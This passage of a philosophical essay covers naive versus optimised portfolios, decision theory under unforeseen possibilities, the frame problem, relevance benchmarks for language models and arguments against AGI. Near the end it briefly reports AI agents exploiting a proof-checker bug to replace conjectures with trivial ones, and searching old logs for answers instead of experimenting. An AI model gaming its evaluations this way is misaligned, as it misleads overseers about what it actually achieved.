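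DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested this equal division, known as the 1/N rule, against 14 optimising models on seven sets of monthly returns. These covered sectors of the US stock market, industries, national share indexes, and groups of shares sorted by company size and value. Their 2006 draft, *1/N*, describes the procedure. The researchers gave each model the returns for the previous 60 or 120 months. From these, most models estimated each asset's average return, how much that return varies, and how closely the assets move together, whereas the 1/N rule needs no estimates. Each model then chose a portfolio, and the researchers recorded its return the following month. They moved forward a month and repeated the process until the data ran out.

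Their main measure was the Sharpe ratio, which is a portfolio's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. They also measured how much trading each strategy required and what risk-free return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio. None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal shares on any of these measures. On the US sector data, Markowitz's basic model would have had a Sharpe ratio of 0.38 if it had been given the averages for the whole period in advance, twice the 0.19 for equal shares. With only past data, its ratio was 0.08. On the national indexes, its ratio would have been 0.21 with hindsight, compared with 0.13 for equal shares, but was −0.07 with only past data.

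The draft explains the failure with two assets that both really earn 8% a year on average. They vary equally, and their correlation is 0.99, so they almost always move together. The best portfolio is half of each. Now suppose that the investor's data happen to suggest 9% for the first asset. In Markowitz's model, the holdings should be in the ratio

(9 − 0.99 × 8) : (8 − 0.99 × 9) = 1.08 : −0.91.

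Dividing each number by their sum, 0.17, gives 635% of the investor's wealth in the first asset and −535% in the second. Because of an error of one percentage point, the investor would have to sell borrowed shares worth more than five times his wealth.

More data would reduce such errors. Using figures based on the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculate that Markowitz's basic model needs about 250 years of monthly data to beat equal shares if there are 25 assets, and about 500 years if there are 50. Investors typically use five or ten years. They also assume that the assets' average returns and risks stay the same for the whole period. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the study and found that the optimising models still didn't beat equal shares systematically.

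So errors in estimating the inputs can outweigh the gains from optimisation, even if the optimisation is perfect. It doesn't follow that simple rules are generally better. DeMiguel and colleagues say they used equal shares only as a benchmark, and they expect optimisation to do better with few assets and a long record. The model with the best Sharpe ratios was itself an optimiser. It left out average returns, which are especially hard to estimate, and ruled out selling borrowed shares. A superintelligence could presumably learn when to use such precautions, but more computing power wouldn't give it a longer record of monthly returns. To do much better, it would need other evidence, such as company accounts.

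The study provides no evidence about framing, because the researchers gave every strategy the same assets and judged them all by the same tests. No strategy could look for a new kind of investment or question what the money was for. Equal shares also depend heavily on how the assets are listed. An investor who divides money equally among ten sector funds puts 10% into technology. If the fund manager splits the technology fund in two, the same rule puts 2/11, or about 18%, into technology, although nothing about the companies has changed.

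### Repairing an incomplete list

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a version of decision theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) that is less sensitive to how one divides up the possibilities. Savage's states have fixed probabilities, whatever the person does. Jeffrey's probabilities depend on the act, and his rule applies to acts and outcomes alike. The value of an act *A* is

V(*A*) = Σ P(*X* | *A*) × V(*A* and *X*),

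where the *X*s are any set of possibilities of which exactly one must come true. The total is the same for every such set, a property that philosophers call partition invariance.

Suppose the council considers only whether the river floods. If it builds the wall and the river floods, one flood in five will come over the top, so the expected loss in that case is 8 + 0.2 × 400 = 88. If the river doesn't flood, the loss is 8. The total is 0.1 × 88 + 0.9 × 8 = 16, the same as when the council lists the two kinds of flood separately. But the council could write down 88 only because it had already thought about water coming over the wall. Before the engineer spoke, it would have written 8. Under partition invariance, a coarse description and a fine one agree if the values in the coarse one already take account of the details. The council still has to find those details, and options such as buying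 out the houses, in some other way.

Other theorists have asked how people should change their beliefs when they discover something they had never considered. Ordinary Bayesian learning can't represent this, because evidence only removes states. In Karni and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010), the list of states can grow. States are built from acts and consequences, and each state specifies what every act would lead to. Two acts and two consequences make four states, and discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. People can also discover that an act has a consequence they had thought impossible. French doctors in Panama, for example, stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, not knowing that the mosquitoes breeding in the bowls carried yellow fever.

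After such a discovery, people in Karni and Vierø's model move probability proportionally from the old states to the new ones, so that an old state that was twice as likely as another stays twice as likely. Karni and Vierø derive this rule from axioms about preference, much as Savage derived his, but the axioms don't determine how much probability the new states should get. In *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) show that the remaining probabilities can be calculated if one knows how likely each newly discovered result is, and if what one act leads to is independent of what the others lead to. Independence fails for the wall, because the same river determines what happens with it and without it.

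The proportional rule also fits the council's case badly. The council starts with two states: the river doesn't flood (0.9), or it floods and the wall would hold (0.1). It then learns of a third, in which the river floods and the wall fails, with probability 0.02. The rule reduces the probabilities of the old states to 0.882 and 0.098, which raises the total probability of a flood from 0.1 to 0.118. But learning that walls can fail is no reason to expect more floods. The council can keep the total at 0.1 by describing its discovery as a division of the old flood state into two, though the new probabilities then depend on how it describes what it has learned.

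Binmore proposes a more cautious method that suits this case better. A person keeps the old probabilities and uses them only to set limits on the new ones. Since a flood over the wall is one kind of flood, its probability is between 0 and 0.1, and the expected loss with the wall is between 8 and 48. The expected loss from doing nothing is 10, so the limits alone don't settle the decision. Binmore would then take a weighted average of the upper and lower probabilities, but the council would still have to choose the weights.

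These methods apply after a surprise. To prepare for one, a person can add a catch-all hypothesis, "something I haven't thought of", and give it some probability. In the council's first calculation, the wall was ahead by 2 (8 to 10). If the council now adds a probability of 0.05 for unforeseen trouble, and the trouble would cost the same with or without the wall, the wall is still better. If the trouble would cost over 40 more with the wall, the wall is worse, because 0.05 × 40 = 2, which cancels its lead. The council can't tell which is true without some idea of what the trouble would be. Karni and Vierø (2016) developed a formal theory of people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine. In it, people assign a utility to consequences they can't describe and which may not exist. An economist can use the theory to represent how wary someone is of the unknown, but the council can't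 use it to work out how wary to be of this wall.

The most ambitious reply is to begin with a prior over every computable world, giving more weight to simpler ones, so that no computable possibility is missing from the list. Nobody can compute this prior exactly, and an agent that could would still need a way to score the outcomes. The buy-out came out best, at a cost of 5, because the council counted only money. An agent could predict every flood correctly and still not know whether to count the residents' distress at leaving their homes as well. If that distress counts as a further loss of 6, the buy-out's total loss is 11, and the council should do nothing.

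## Relevance and the frame problem

The engineer helped the council by mentioning one fact about flood walls, that water can come over the top. She left out thousands of other facts she knew about walls, such as the colour of the bricks. Philosophers use "frame problem" to mean the question of how a machine could likewise find the facts that matter without examining every fact it has. They took the name from a narrower problem in logic that the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969.

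### Saying what stays the same

McCarthy and Hayes wanted programs to work out the results of actions by logical deduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, an entry by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, explains the difficulty with an object that someone paints and then moves. It is easiest to see with two blocks. Block A is red and on the table, and block B is green and on the shelf. The program has two rules:

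- After you paint a block a colour, it has that colour.
- After you move a block to a place, it is in that place.

Now the program paints A blue and moves it to the floor. It can deduce that A is on the floor, but not that A is blue, because neither rule excludes moving a block from changing its colour. It can't deduce anything about B either. It needs four more statements, which logicians call frame axioms: moving a block doesn't change its colour, painting a block doesn't change its position, painting one block doesn't change the other's colour, and moving one block doesn't move the other. In general, a programmer with *M* actions and *N* properties has to write almost *M* × *N* frame axioms. A household robot with 100 actions and 1,000 properties to track would need nearly 100,000.

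People assume that things stay as they are unless there is a reason for them to change. Classical logic can't express this assumption, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If the program has concluded that A is still blue after the move, and is then told that the move ended in a pot of red paint, it should withdraw the conclusion.

Researchers therefore developed logics in which new information can cancel old conclusions. In McCarthy's version, circumscription, the programmer writes that a block keeps its colour unless something abnormal happens to it, and the program reasons only from the interpretations with as little abnormality as possible. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described a flaw in this approach in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986). In their example, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man called Fred. We expect the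 gun to stay loaded and Fred to die. But in another interpretation the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. The unloading counts as abnormal, but so does Fred's change from alive to dead, and the logic provides no basis for preferring one interpretation to the other.

Other methods get this case right. Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* tells the history of a rule that Raymond Reiter published in 1980. Under this rule, a program assumes that whatever was true before an action is still true afterwards, unless that leads to a contradiction. Suppose Alice is in a room and Bob enters from outside. Nothing contradicts the assumption that Alice is still in the room, so the program concludes that she is. It drops the assumption that Bob is still outside, because people who enter a room are in it. Nobody had tested Reiter's rule on real examples until 1987,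 when researchers noticed that the programming language Prolog already worked in much the same way. Another formalism, the event calculus, treats a fact as true if an earlier event made it true and no event since has made it false. Shanahan, who published a book on such methods in 1997, now considers the narrow problem "more-or-less solved".

### Dennett's robots

All these logics require someone to describe what each action does. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines a robot, R1, whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls out the wagon that the battery is on, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this but didn't work out that pulling the wagon out would bring the bomb with it.

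R1's designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. Their third robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant. The bomb goes off while R2D1 is still outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore.

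Reiter's rule wouldn't have saved R1. If the description of the action mentions only the wagon and the battery, nothing contradicts the assumption that the bomb stays in the room. A programmer can add that whatever is on a wagon moves with it, but other facts will still be missing. For example, a robot might carry a plate to the table and expect the turkey on it to stay in the kitchen. Statements about relevance don't help a purely deductive system either. Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who pointed out that such a system would still derive all the unwanted conclusions, then derive more conclusions about how irrelevant they were.

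More knowledge doesn't help by itself. Dennett supposes that R1D1 has an exact probability for every effect of its action, including 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. Bostrom's ideal reasoner would use all these numbers at once, but a robot with only a few minutes has to find the one about the bomb. Dennett says that a walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff unless it can find the right knowledge at the right time. A superintelligence would know far more than R1D1, so it would have more to search through.

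### The regress argument

Some philosophers concluded that no program of this kind could select what is relevant. We can set out their argument in four steps:

1. To act sensibly, an agent must select the facts that are relevant to what it is doing.
2. A program selects facts by applying a rule to them.
3. The right rule depends on the situation.
4. To recognise the situation, the program must select its relevant features, and for that it needs another rule.

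The same thing then happens with the new rule, so the program never gets started. The encyclopedia entry illustrates the third step with a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup. If it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now clear. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI from the 1960s onwards, called the result a "regress of contexts".

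R2D1's difficulty is slightly different. It has a rule that works, but it runs out of time applying the rule to every implication. A faster computer would help R2D1, but not a program that needs a further rule before it can apply any rule.

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, reached a similar conclusion by thinking about how people revise their beliefs. Evidence for a scientific theory can come from anywhere, and Fodor argued that the same is true of everyday beliefs. In the city with the failing hospital, a new railway timetable could turn out to be causing the shortage of nurses, because many of them live down the line and the last train now leaves before the late shift ends. A program that considers only facts about hospitals will sometimes miss such causes. But if it may consider anything, it has what Fodor called "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". He regarded this as a fundamental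 barrier to explaining belief revision as computation.

Fast search doesn't remove the barrier. The encyclopedia entry points out that a search engine can go through billions of pages in a fraction of a second and find every one that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin". But someone first has to think of looking for the two together.

Fodor also questioned the assumption that most things stay the same. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge then changes every particle in the universe. Logicians can describe this change easily, but it shows that "most things stay the same" is true only if someone has chosen sensible properties to keep track of. (Equal shares had the same weakness, since they depended on how the fund manager divided up the funds.)

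Drawing on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, Dreyfus denied that people begin with neutral facts and then pick out the relevant ones. Someone who knows how to make tea sees the cup as a thing to fill, because of a "background familiarity" with how things behave. People rely on the same familiarity with puzzles. McCarthy imagined giving someone the old problem of getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a boat for two. The person suggests using a bridge half a mile upstream. Told that there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter, and when he hears the official solution he objects that the boat might have no oars. We could never list everything the puzzle excludes, but most people understand what kind of answer it calls for. So even a well-posed problem depends on some unstated understanding. However, as Shanahan notes, Dreyfus doesn't explain how background familiarity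 lets people work out what is relevant.

### Where the regress stops

Dennett thinks that the frame problem is "everyone's problem", because brains are also finite and have to act in time. People do manage tasks like retrieving the battery from the room, so unless brains work by non-physical means, at least one step of the argument must be false for brains. That step may then be false for some machines too.

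One reply is that people don't really solve the problem either. McDermott argued that they often fail to foresee the consequences of what they do, even when they have all the information they need. People lock their keys in their cars, and plan how to get a piano upstairs only to find that it won't go round the corner. Dennett suggests that we avoid worse trouble partly by checking our progress as we go. Fodor was right to answer that human error doesn't explain how people decide what to consider. But McDermott's point does lower the standard for machines, because no person could prove they had overlooked nothing, and a robot that had to prove it would never move.

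A program can use shortcuts if occasional mistakes are acceptable. McDermott described one, which is to "let sleeping dogs lie" and update only the facts an action directly concerns. A robot that takes a cup from the cupboard would then record the cup's new position, but not the new position of a spoon inside it. Minsky and Roger Schank gave programs stereotypes of common situations, such as a visit to a restaurant, with a list of what to expect and what to look out for. Dennett thought these systems worked well when the world matched the stereotype, but behaved like misled insects when it didn't, until a programmer corrected them.

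Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 2005 that no single part of the mind has to judge relevance. In their model, many specialised processes run at once, each detecting its own kind of thing, and compete for access to a shared "global workspace". All the processes can then respond to whatever gets in. In R1's case, a process that deals with explosives would react to the bomb on the wagon, and its message would interrupt the plan. Simon's architect had a similar mechanism, which recognised features of a design and called up further requirements. This division of labour deals well with R2D1's shortage of time, but it doesn't explain why the process for explosives should win for a bomb on the wagon but lose for a picture of one.

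Present-day language models settle such competitions by training. To produce each new word, a model gives every earlier piece of text a score *s*, and then turns the scores into weights:

*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ), summed over all the pieces *j*.

Three pieces with scores of 3, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the first has the most influence on the next step. The model repeats this many times with different sets of scores. During training, the computer adjusts the numbers that produce the scores whenever they lead to a bad prediction, so nobody has to write a rule for when to give "bomb" a high score.

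This undermines the second step of the argument. The computer follows rules, but they are rules of arithmetic, and it doesn't need to classify the situation before applying them. The scores depend on the text, so the same word can matter in a story about a robbery and not in a recipe. The model goes through all the text it is given, as R2D1 went through its implications, but the arithmetic is quick and the text is finite. It doesn't go through everything it learned in training, because it doesn't store that as a list of facts. A fact that isn't in the text has to come from what the model has learned, and the formula doesn't guarantee that it will.

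### Relevance realization

The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and two colleagues proposed in 2012 that people make large problems manageable through a process they called relevance realization. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theory and turns it into a method for language models. According to the theory, what is relevant depends on a person's goal, but knowing the goal isn't enough to tell what is relevant. People find this out by interacting with their surroundings. What they learn changes what they attend to next, and they gradually arrive at a representation of the problem that they can work with. The theory addresses where a solver's representation comes from, a question that Simon and Newell left open.

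Theologitis and colleagues illustrate their method with Bram Stoker's novel *Dracula*, which consists of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings. The task is to identify and count the people Dracula killed on the voyage to England and during his stay. A newspaper reports an unidentified corpse tied to the helm of a ship, and the captain's log ends with his plan to tie his hands to the wheel. Neither document mentions Dracula by name, but a reader who has seen both can infer that the corpse is the captain's.

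Their program, R3Con, has a language model summarise what each document contributes to the task. The model then summarises each document again, this time with the summaries of all the others but without the document's own, so that it reads the document afresh. Next the model designs a table or other structure to suit the task and fills it in from the documents, and a coding agent works out the answer from the result. R3Con found all 13 victims, while the nine rival methods all missed deaths on the ship.

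The researchers also tested R3Con on two sets of questions about large collections of documents in fields such as finance, law and science. On CorpusQA, where an answer may depend on hundreds of documents, it beat the best rival using the same language model by 19.9 percentage points. On Loong, which includes questions that require comparing documents or following a chain of evidence, it won by 8.4 points. On CorpusQA, R3Con with a fairly small model also beat Anthropic's coding agent running the much larger Claude Sonnet 5, at less than a third of the cost.

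These scores show that reading everything again in the light of what one has found is a good way to use a large archive. They provide less support for Vervaeke's theory as an answer to Fodor. R3Con doesn't avoid examining irrelevant material: with 300 documents, it reads all 300 twice and then a third time to fill in the table. The instructions tell the model to keep what is relevant to the task, so the judgement of relevance still comes from the model's training. And somebody has already chosen the question and collected the documents. (Vervaeke has since joined Jaeger in arguing that only living things can realize relevance.)

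### Tests with distracting and missing facts

In the easiest kind of test, the model gets a list of facts and has to pick out the ones that matter. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, told 13 models to act as a guide in a city where ten things were happening, including children playing in a square and an apartment building about to collapse. The models had to identify which of these affected the route to the library, then change the route when a path closed and the visitor also wanted to catch a train to a museum. Several commercial models did well in all five trials. But Oka had already reduced the city to ten facts, and nobody had done this for Dennett's robots.

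In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chat assistants whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. He did not mention that the car had to be there, and all four told him to walk. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that the question then drew 943 comments on the website Hacker News, where readers connected it with the frame problem.

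Wu, Xue and colleagues built 1,145 requests with a similar catch for *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling an electric car at a petrol station. Each includes numbers that can lead the model to start calculating. The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the obstacle and declined to go on in 54.8% of cases, and eight models did so in fewer than 30%. Models did worse when requests contained more numbers. The researchers selected requests that a strong model had got wrong, so these figures don't show how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use.

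In many cases, the models could supply the missing fact when Wu and colleagues asked about it without the surrounding task, so ignorance isn't the only cause of these failures. One model, GLM-5.1, mentioned the obstacle but went along with the request anyway in 44% of cases. It had found the relevant fact but didn't act on it, which is a different fault from R1's.

A model can also give the right answer for a bad reason. One that always recommends driving will pass the car-wash test. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small change, such as "couch" to "lamp", removes the hidden obstacle and reverses the best answer. They scored each model by

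*S* = *p*(with obstacle) − *p*(without obstacle),

where *p* is how often the model chooses the action that the obstacle would require. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it every time it was necessary, but also 18% of the time when it wasn't, for a score of 0.82. The human raters scored 0.87, though their ratings had also determined which pairs went into the test, which gave them an advantage. Only one of the ten models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored higher than they did, at 0.88.

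To see how seven models arrive at their answers, Li and colleagues also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly each model leaned towards "walk" or "drive". For a trip to a coffee shop, the models leaned less towards walking as the distance grew. Distance shouldn't matter for the car wash, but the models' preferences changed with it in much the same way, with a roughly constant shift towards driving. Six of the seven recommended walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, was right at every distance only because it had little preference for walking to begin with. On a scale where positive numbers favour walking, it scored 0.9 for a coffee shop 10 metres away, and the car wash lowered its scores by about 2.5.

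So these models did take account of the need to bring the car, but they weighed it against the distance when it should have settled the question. A system that works by weighing considerations could easily make this mistake, though a network can also learn that some facts override others.

Irrelevant text can also undo good reasoning. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in 100 out of 100 trials when given only short instructions on how to reason. When the same instructions were placed inside two longer prompts of the kind commercial products use, it was right in 0 out of 20 trials with one and 6 out of 20 with the other. The test covered only one model and one question, but the model's knowledge was the same and only the surrounding text differed.

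All these models are older than Claude Opus 5.5, but the leading models in Yang and colleagues' tests also had trouble with unstated constraints.

### What became of Dreyfus's predictions

Dreyfus argued that AI had succeeded only in narrow domains such as chess, where the set of possibly relevant facts is fixed in advance, whereas people can cope with an endless variety of contexts. In 2008, he still thought AI would have to become more Heideggerian to do the same. This prediction failed, because language models deal with questions on almost any subject, and their designers didn't follow Heidegger or give them human bodies and needs.

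Dreyfus's criticism of handwritten rules has lasted better. Researchers achieved this breadth by training networks on enormous numbers of examples, after others had spent decades trying to write common sense down as facts and axioms. Dreyfus admired the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of the brain, in which past experience leaves stable patterns of activity that classify new situations. A trained network resembles that model more than it resembles R1D1. His defenders can therefore say that AI advanced by abandoning the approach he attacked, but they can't also say that no algorithm can handle open-ended contexts, because a trained network runs on an ordinary computer.

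Fodor's question about where to stop still applies, in a weaker form. Training explains how a network comes to treat some facts as relevant, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will choose well in a situation unlike its examples. An AI that has read about many struggling hospitals will probably ask where the nurses live. If the cause has never affected a hospital before, the AI's training may give it no reason to look there. It could then widen its search, and a faster machine could search more widely than the council, but neither the machine nor the council would have a general test for whether anything relevant was left.

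## Uses and possibilities that cannot be listed in advance

A wide enough search would find the timetable that keeps nurses away from the hospital, because it is a fact about the city whether or not anyone notices it. Some biologists argue that organisms also find new uses for the things around them, which no search can do. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, conclude that true artificial general intelligence is impossible on any machine that only runs algorithms. If they are right, neither better training nor more computing power will produce it.

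Their argument is about affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's word for what the surroundings offer an agent, for good or ill. A step lets most people climb, but it stops someone in a wheelchair. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, compare a porpoise, which glides through water, with a paramecium, a single-celled organism so small that it has to drill through water as if through syrup. A full list of affordances would therefore have to cover every kind of agent as well as every kind of thing.

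### The screwdriver and the coconut

People use screwdrivers to turn screws, but also to open paint tins, wedge doors and scrape putty off windows. Roli and colleagues hold that nobody could list all of a screwdriver's uses in advance, because they depend on what people want and what else they have to hand, and both keep changing. We also can't deduce one use from another. An engine block makes a good paperweight, its cylinders can hold wine bottles, and its corners can crack coconuts, but someone who knows only the first use can't infer the others.

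From this they reason roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can list all the uses of a thing in advance.
2. An algorithm deduces its results from a fixed stock of objects, properties and rules.
3. It can therefore find a use only if that use already follows from its stock.
4. Organisms find uses that follow from no fixed stock.
5. So organisms do some things that no algorithm can do.

A planning program could work out how to open the coconut if a programmer had told it that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. Roli and colleagues say that the program wouldn't have discovered anything in that case. They also imagine a robot without this information that bumps into the block and registers that it is hard and sharp. The robot has no reason to think this matters more than the fact that the block moved to the left. If the solution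 takes several steps, the robot can't tell whether it is getting closer, so it can succeed only by luck.

### From "no list" to "no algorithm"

The first premise is plausible, but it doesn't rule out an algorithm that finds new uses. Turing's work implies that no algorithm can list all the programs that never stop without including some that do. But a simple algorithm can produce as many programs that never stop as we like, such as programs that count upwards for ever from 1, from 2, and so on. An algorithm can therefore keep finding new members of a set that no algorithm could list in full. People also find new uses for a screwdriver without being able to list them all.

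The fixed stock in the second premise also needn't contain anything about coconuts. A program that printed every possible string of 29 letters and spaces would print "crack coconuts on its corners", along with about 3 × 10⁴¹ others, even if its programmer had never heard of a coconut. The program would be useless because it had no way to separate the strings that describe good ideas from the rest. But separating them is the problem of finding what is relevant, and trained networks have made progress on that problem without a rule for each case.

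Roli and colleagues anticipate this reply. They accept that nobody writes out a network's concepts, but say that the algorithm and the training data still fix them implicitly. They add that designers choose what the training rewards. They make the same argument about Avida, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Some of these programs evolved into parasites, but Roli and colleagues say that the researchers' setup contained this possibility from the start.

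The word "implicitly" makes the claim very hard to test, because a critic can apply it to any use that a program finds. We could equally say that the coconut trick was implicit in a person's eyes, hands and upbringing. A fairer test is whether programs find uses that their designers hadn't thought of, and some clearly do. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a conjecture with something trivial, and others copied the trick. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, reports a similar case from a test in which agents have to discover the hidden rules of simulated worlds. In early runs, agents could see old logs and sometimes searched them for earlier attempts instead of doing experiments, although nobody had told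 them that the logs could supply answers.

These agents worked inside computers, where files and programs have exact descriptions, so their tricks are quite different from using an engine block to open a coconut. But Roli and colleagues apply their argument to all algorithms, and think it applies most obviously to those that operate only inside a computer.

Roli and colleagues also say that an AI system can't act from within, because its inputs entirely determine its outputs and none of its actions come from the history of its own organisation. Yet a language model's answer depends not only on the question but also on billions of numbers set during training, and on anything the model has already written or stored. Two networks with different training can answer the same question differently, as two people can. We could count the training as another input, but then a person's genes and upbringing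 are inputs too. Roli and colleagues can still point out that a network doesn't build or repair itself, but they would then have to explain why that prevents it from finding a new use for an engine block.

### What being alive would add

Their explanation is that an algorithm can't want anything. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) develops this in three contrasts between organisms and algorithms. First, organisms manufacture themselves. A cell, for example, makes its own proteins and fats, maintains the conditions in which they fold and fit together, and controls what passes through its membrane. Its most basic goal, to stay alive, comes from this activity, whereas an algorithm's goals always come from somebody else. Second, organisms are embodied, in that their code and matter are inseparable, while engineers design computers to keep software and hardware apart.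 Third, organisms live in a large world of vague and ambiguous problems, while an algorithm is confined to a small world of instructions and data, where everything is already well-defined.

Savage used "small world" for the description that a person chooses when making a decision. Jaeger uses it for the place where an algorithm exists. The change matters because an algorithm's input can be exactly defined even when the problem it describes is not. When a villager writes to the council's AI about the journey to hospital, the AI receives a string of exactly defined characters, but this doesn't make the villager's problem well-defined, any more than a councillor reading the same letter on a screen would.

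Jaeger and colleagues, including Vervaeke, use the first contrast to argue that algorithms can't deal with relevance. They say that nothing can be relevant to you if nothing is good or bad for you, and that real motivation comes from being fragile and mortal, so an algorithm never encounters the problem of relevance. This would supply the missing premise, but they overlook the difference between what is relevant to oneself and what is relevant to somebody else. A vet can find out what a sick cow needs without needing it herself. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that the vet is alive and has needs of her own. But they would have to show how her wish to stay alive helps her diagnose the cow, and why learning from the records of a million sick cows couldn't help in the same way.

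Jaeger and colleagues also argue that an organism's goals, actions and affordances shape one another, and that no algorithm can capture a process in which each part depends on the others. But computers can handle circular dependence alone. Suppose *x* is 1 + *y*/2 and *y* is 1 + *x*/2. A computer can start by guessing that *y* is 0, which makes *x* 1. It then gets 1.5 for *y*, 1.75 for *x* and 1.875 for *y*, and both numbers approach 2 as it continues. Jaeger and colleagues would say that in living things the list of variables changes as well as their values. But programs can also add variables as they run, so the claim that no algorithm can capture the process needs a proof.

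Robert Rosen, a theoretical biologist, came closest to a proof. He drew an abstract diagram of how an organism maintains itself and showed that such a system "has no largest model". Roli and colleagues note that other researchers have since modelled the diagram on a computer. They compare Rosen's result with Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. On this reading, every formal model of an organism misses some of its behaviour, though we can always extend the model to include what it missed. They add that the truths Gödel's proof concerns are extremely rare in practice. If the same holds for organisms, an algorithm could match almost everything they do, and the limit might never matter to the council.

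It is therefore unclear how far the argument concerns ability. Jaeger allows that algorithms may outdo people at specific tasks, though he calls superintelligence "an unrealistic myth". Roli and colleagues consider the objection that nobody may be able to tell a sophisticated imitation of agency from real agency. They reply that their account explains more about living things, such as how organisms maintain and repair themselves, but they don't offer a test that an imitation would fail. An AI could entirely lack agency in their sense and still tell the council that the empty school next to the hospital would make a good clinic. Whether the AI cares about the patients is a separate question, but it could matter a great deal to people deciding how much to trust it.

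### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach the same conclusion from mathematics in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport (2023) sets out their argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* Landgrebe and Smith hold that engineers can match human intelligence only with software that emulates the human "neurocognitive system", which requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. But the brain is a complex system, and they argue that nobody can model such systems well enough. Its behaviour depends on more than the last step or two, and averaging over space and time loses information about it. For language in particular, they say that no sample of past data is adequate for training.

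Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, replies that this shows at most that human-level AI is impossible in practice. Landgrebe and Smith say that complex systems don't suit "any known type of mathematical model", but someone might still invent a type that does. To show that human-level AI is logically impossible, they would have to prove that no such model could exist.

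Rapaport also doubts that AI needs to emulate a brain. He distinguishes emulation, which copies how a system works, from simulation, which only has to give the same results. For example, two programs can alphabetize the same names by different methods. He thinks most AI researchers need only simulation, and that a machine doesn't have to match any particular person, because human abilities vary and it only has to come within their range. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable either.

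Prediction is an odd requirement in any case. A weather program can simulate realistic storms without being able to predict where lightning will strike next month, and an artificial mayor likewise wouldn't have to predict what the present mayor will say. Landgrebe and Smith also call mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for human-level AI. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, and each word they produce can depend on thousands of earlier ones. Landgrebe and Smith can deny that this is mastery, but dependence on more than the last step or two plainly didn't prevent these conversations.

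### Beliefs that run ahead of the evidence

Even if a machine can find new uses for an engine block, it might not be able to come up with a new theory. Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that AI predicts from past data, whereas people can hold a belief that goes against the data and then look for evidence to support it. Their example is the aeroplane. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than about 50 pounds can fly, and concluded that a flying machine was impossible. The physicist Lord Kelvin and the astronomer Simon Newcomb also dismissed the idea. After one public failure in 1903, the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one to ten million years, but the Wright brothers flew later that year.

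Wilbur Wright described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". He and his brother Orville divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. LeConte had compared the weights of birds, but the Wrights studied how birds position their wings in a turn. They found that the German pioneer Otto Lilienthal had overestimated lift, and they built a wind tunnel to measure it themselves. Felin and Holweg say that no rational Bayesian would have believed in flight at the time, and that the brothers succeeded because they didn't adjust their belief to the existing evidence.

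A Bayesian could also have built the wind tunnel. Suppose an investor in 1899 gives the project a one in a hundred chance of succeeding, an attempt costs $1,000, and success would be worth $1 million. The expected gain is 0.01 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $9,000, so the investor should pay for the attempt even though they expect it to fail. The Wrights also paid close attention to data, although they ignored the conclusions of famous scientists. Felin and Holweg admit that they chose their example with hindsight, and that nobody can tell in advance which unsupported beliefs are delusions. An AI that backed every such belief would waste most of its effort.

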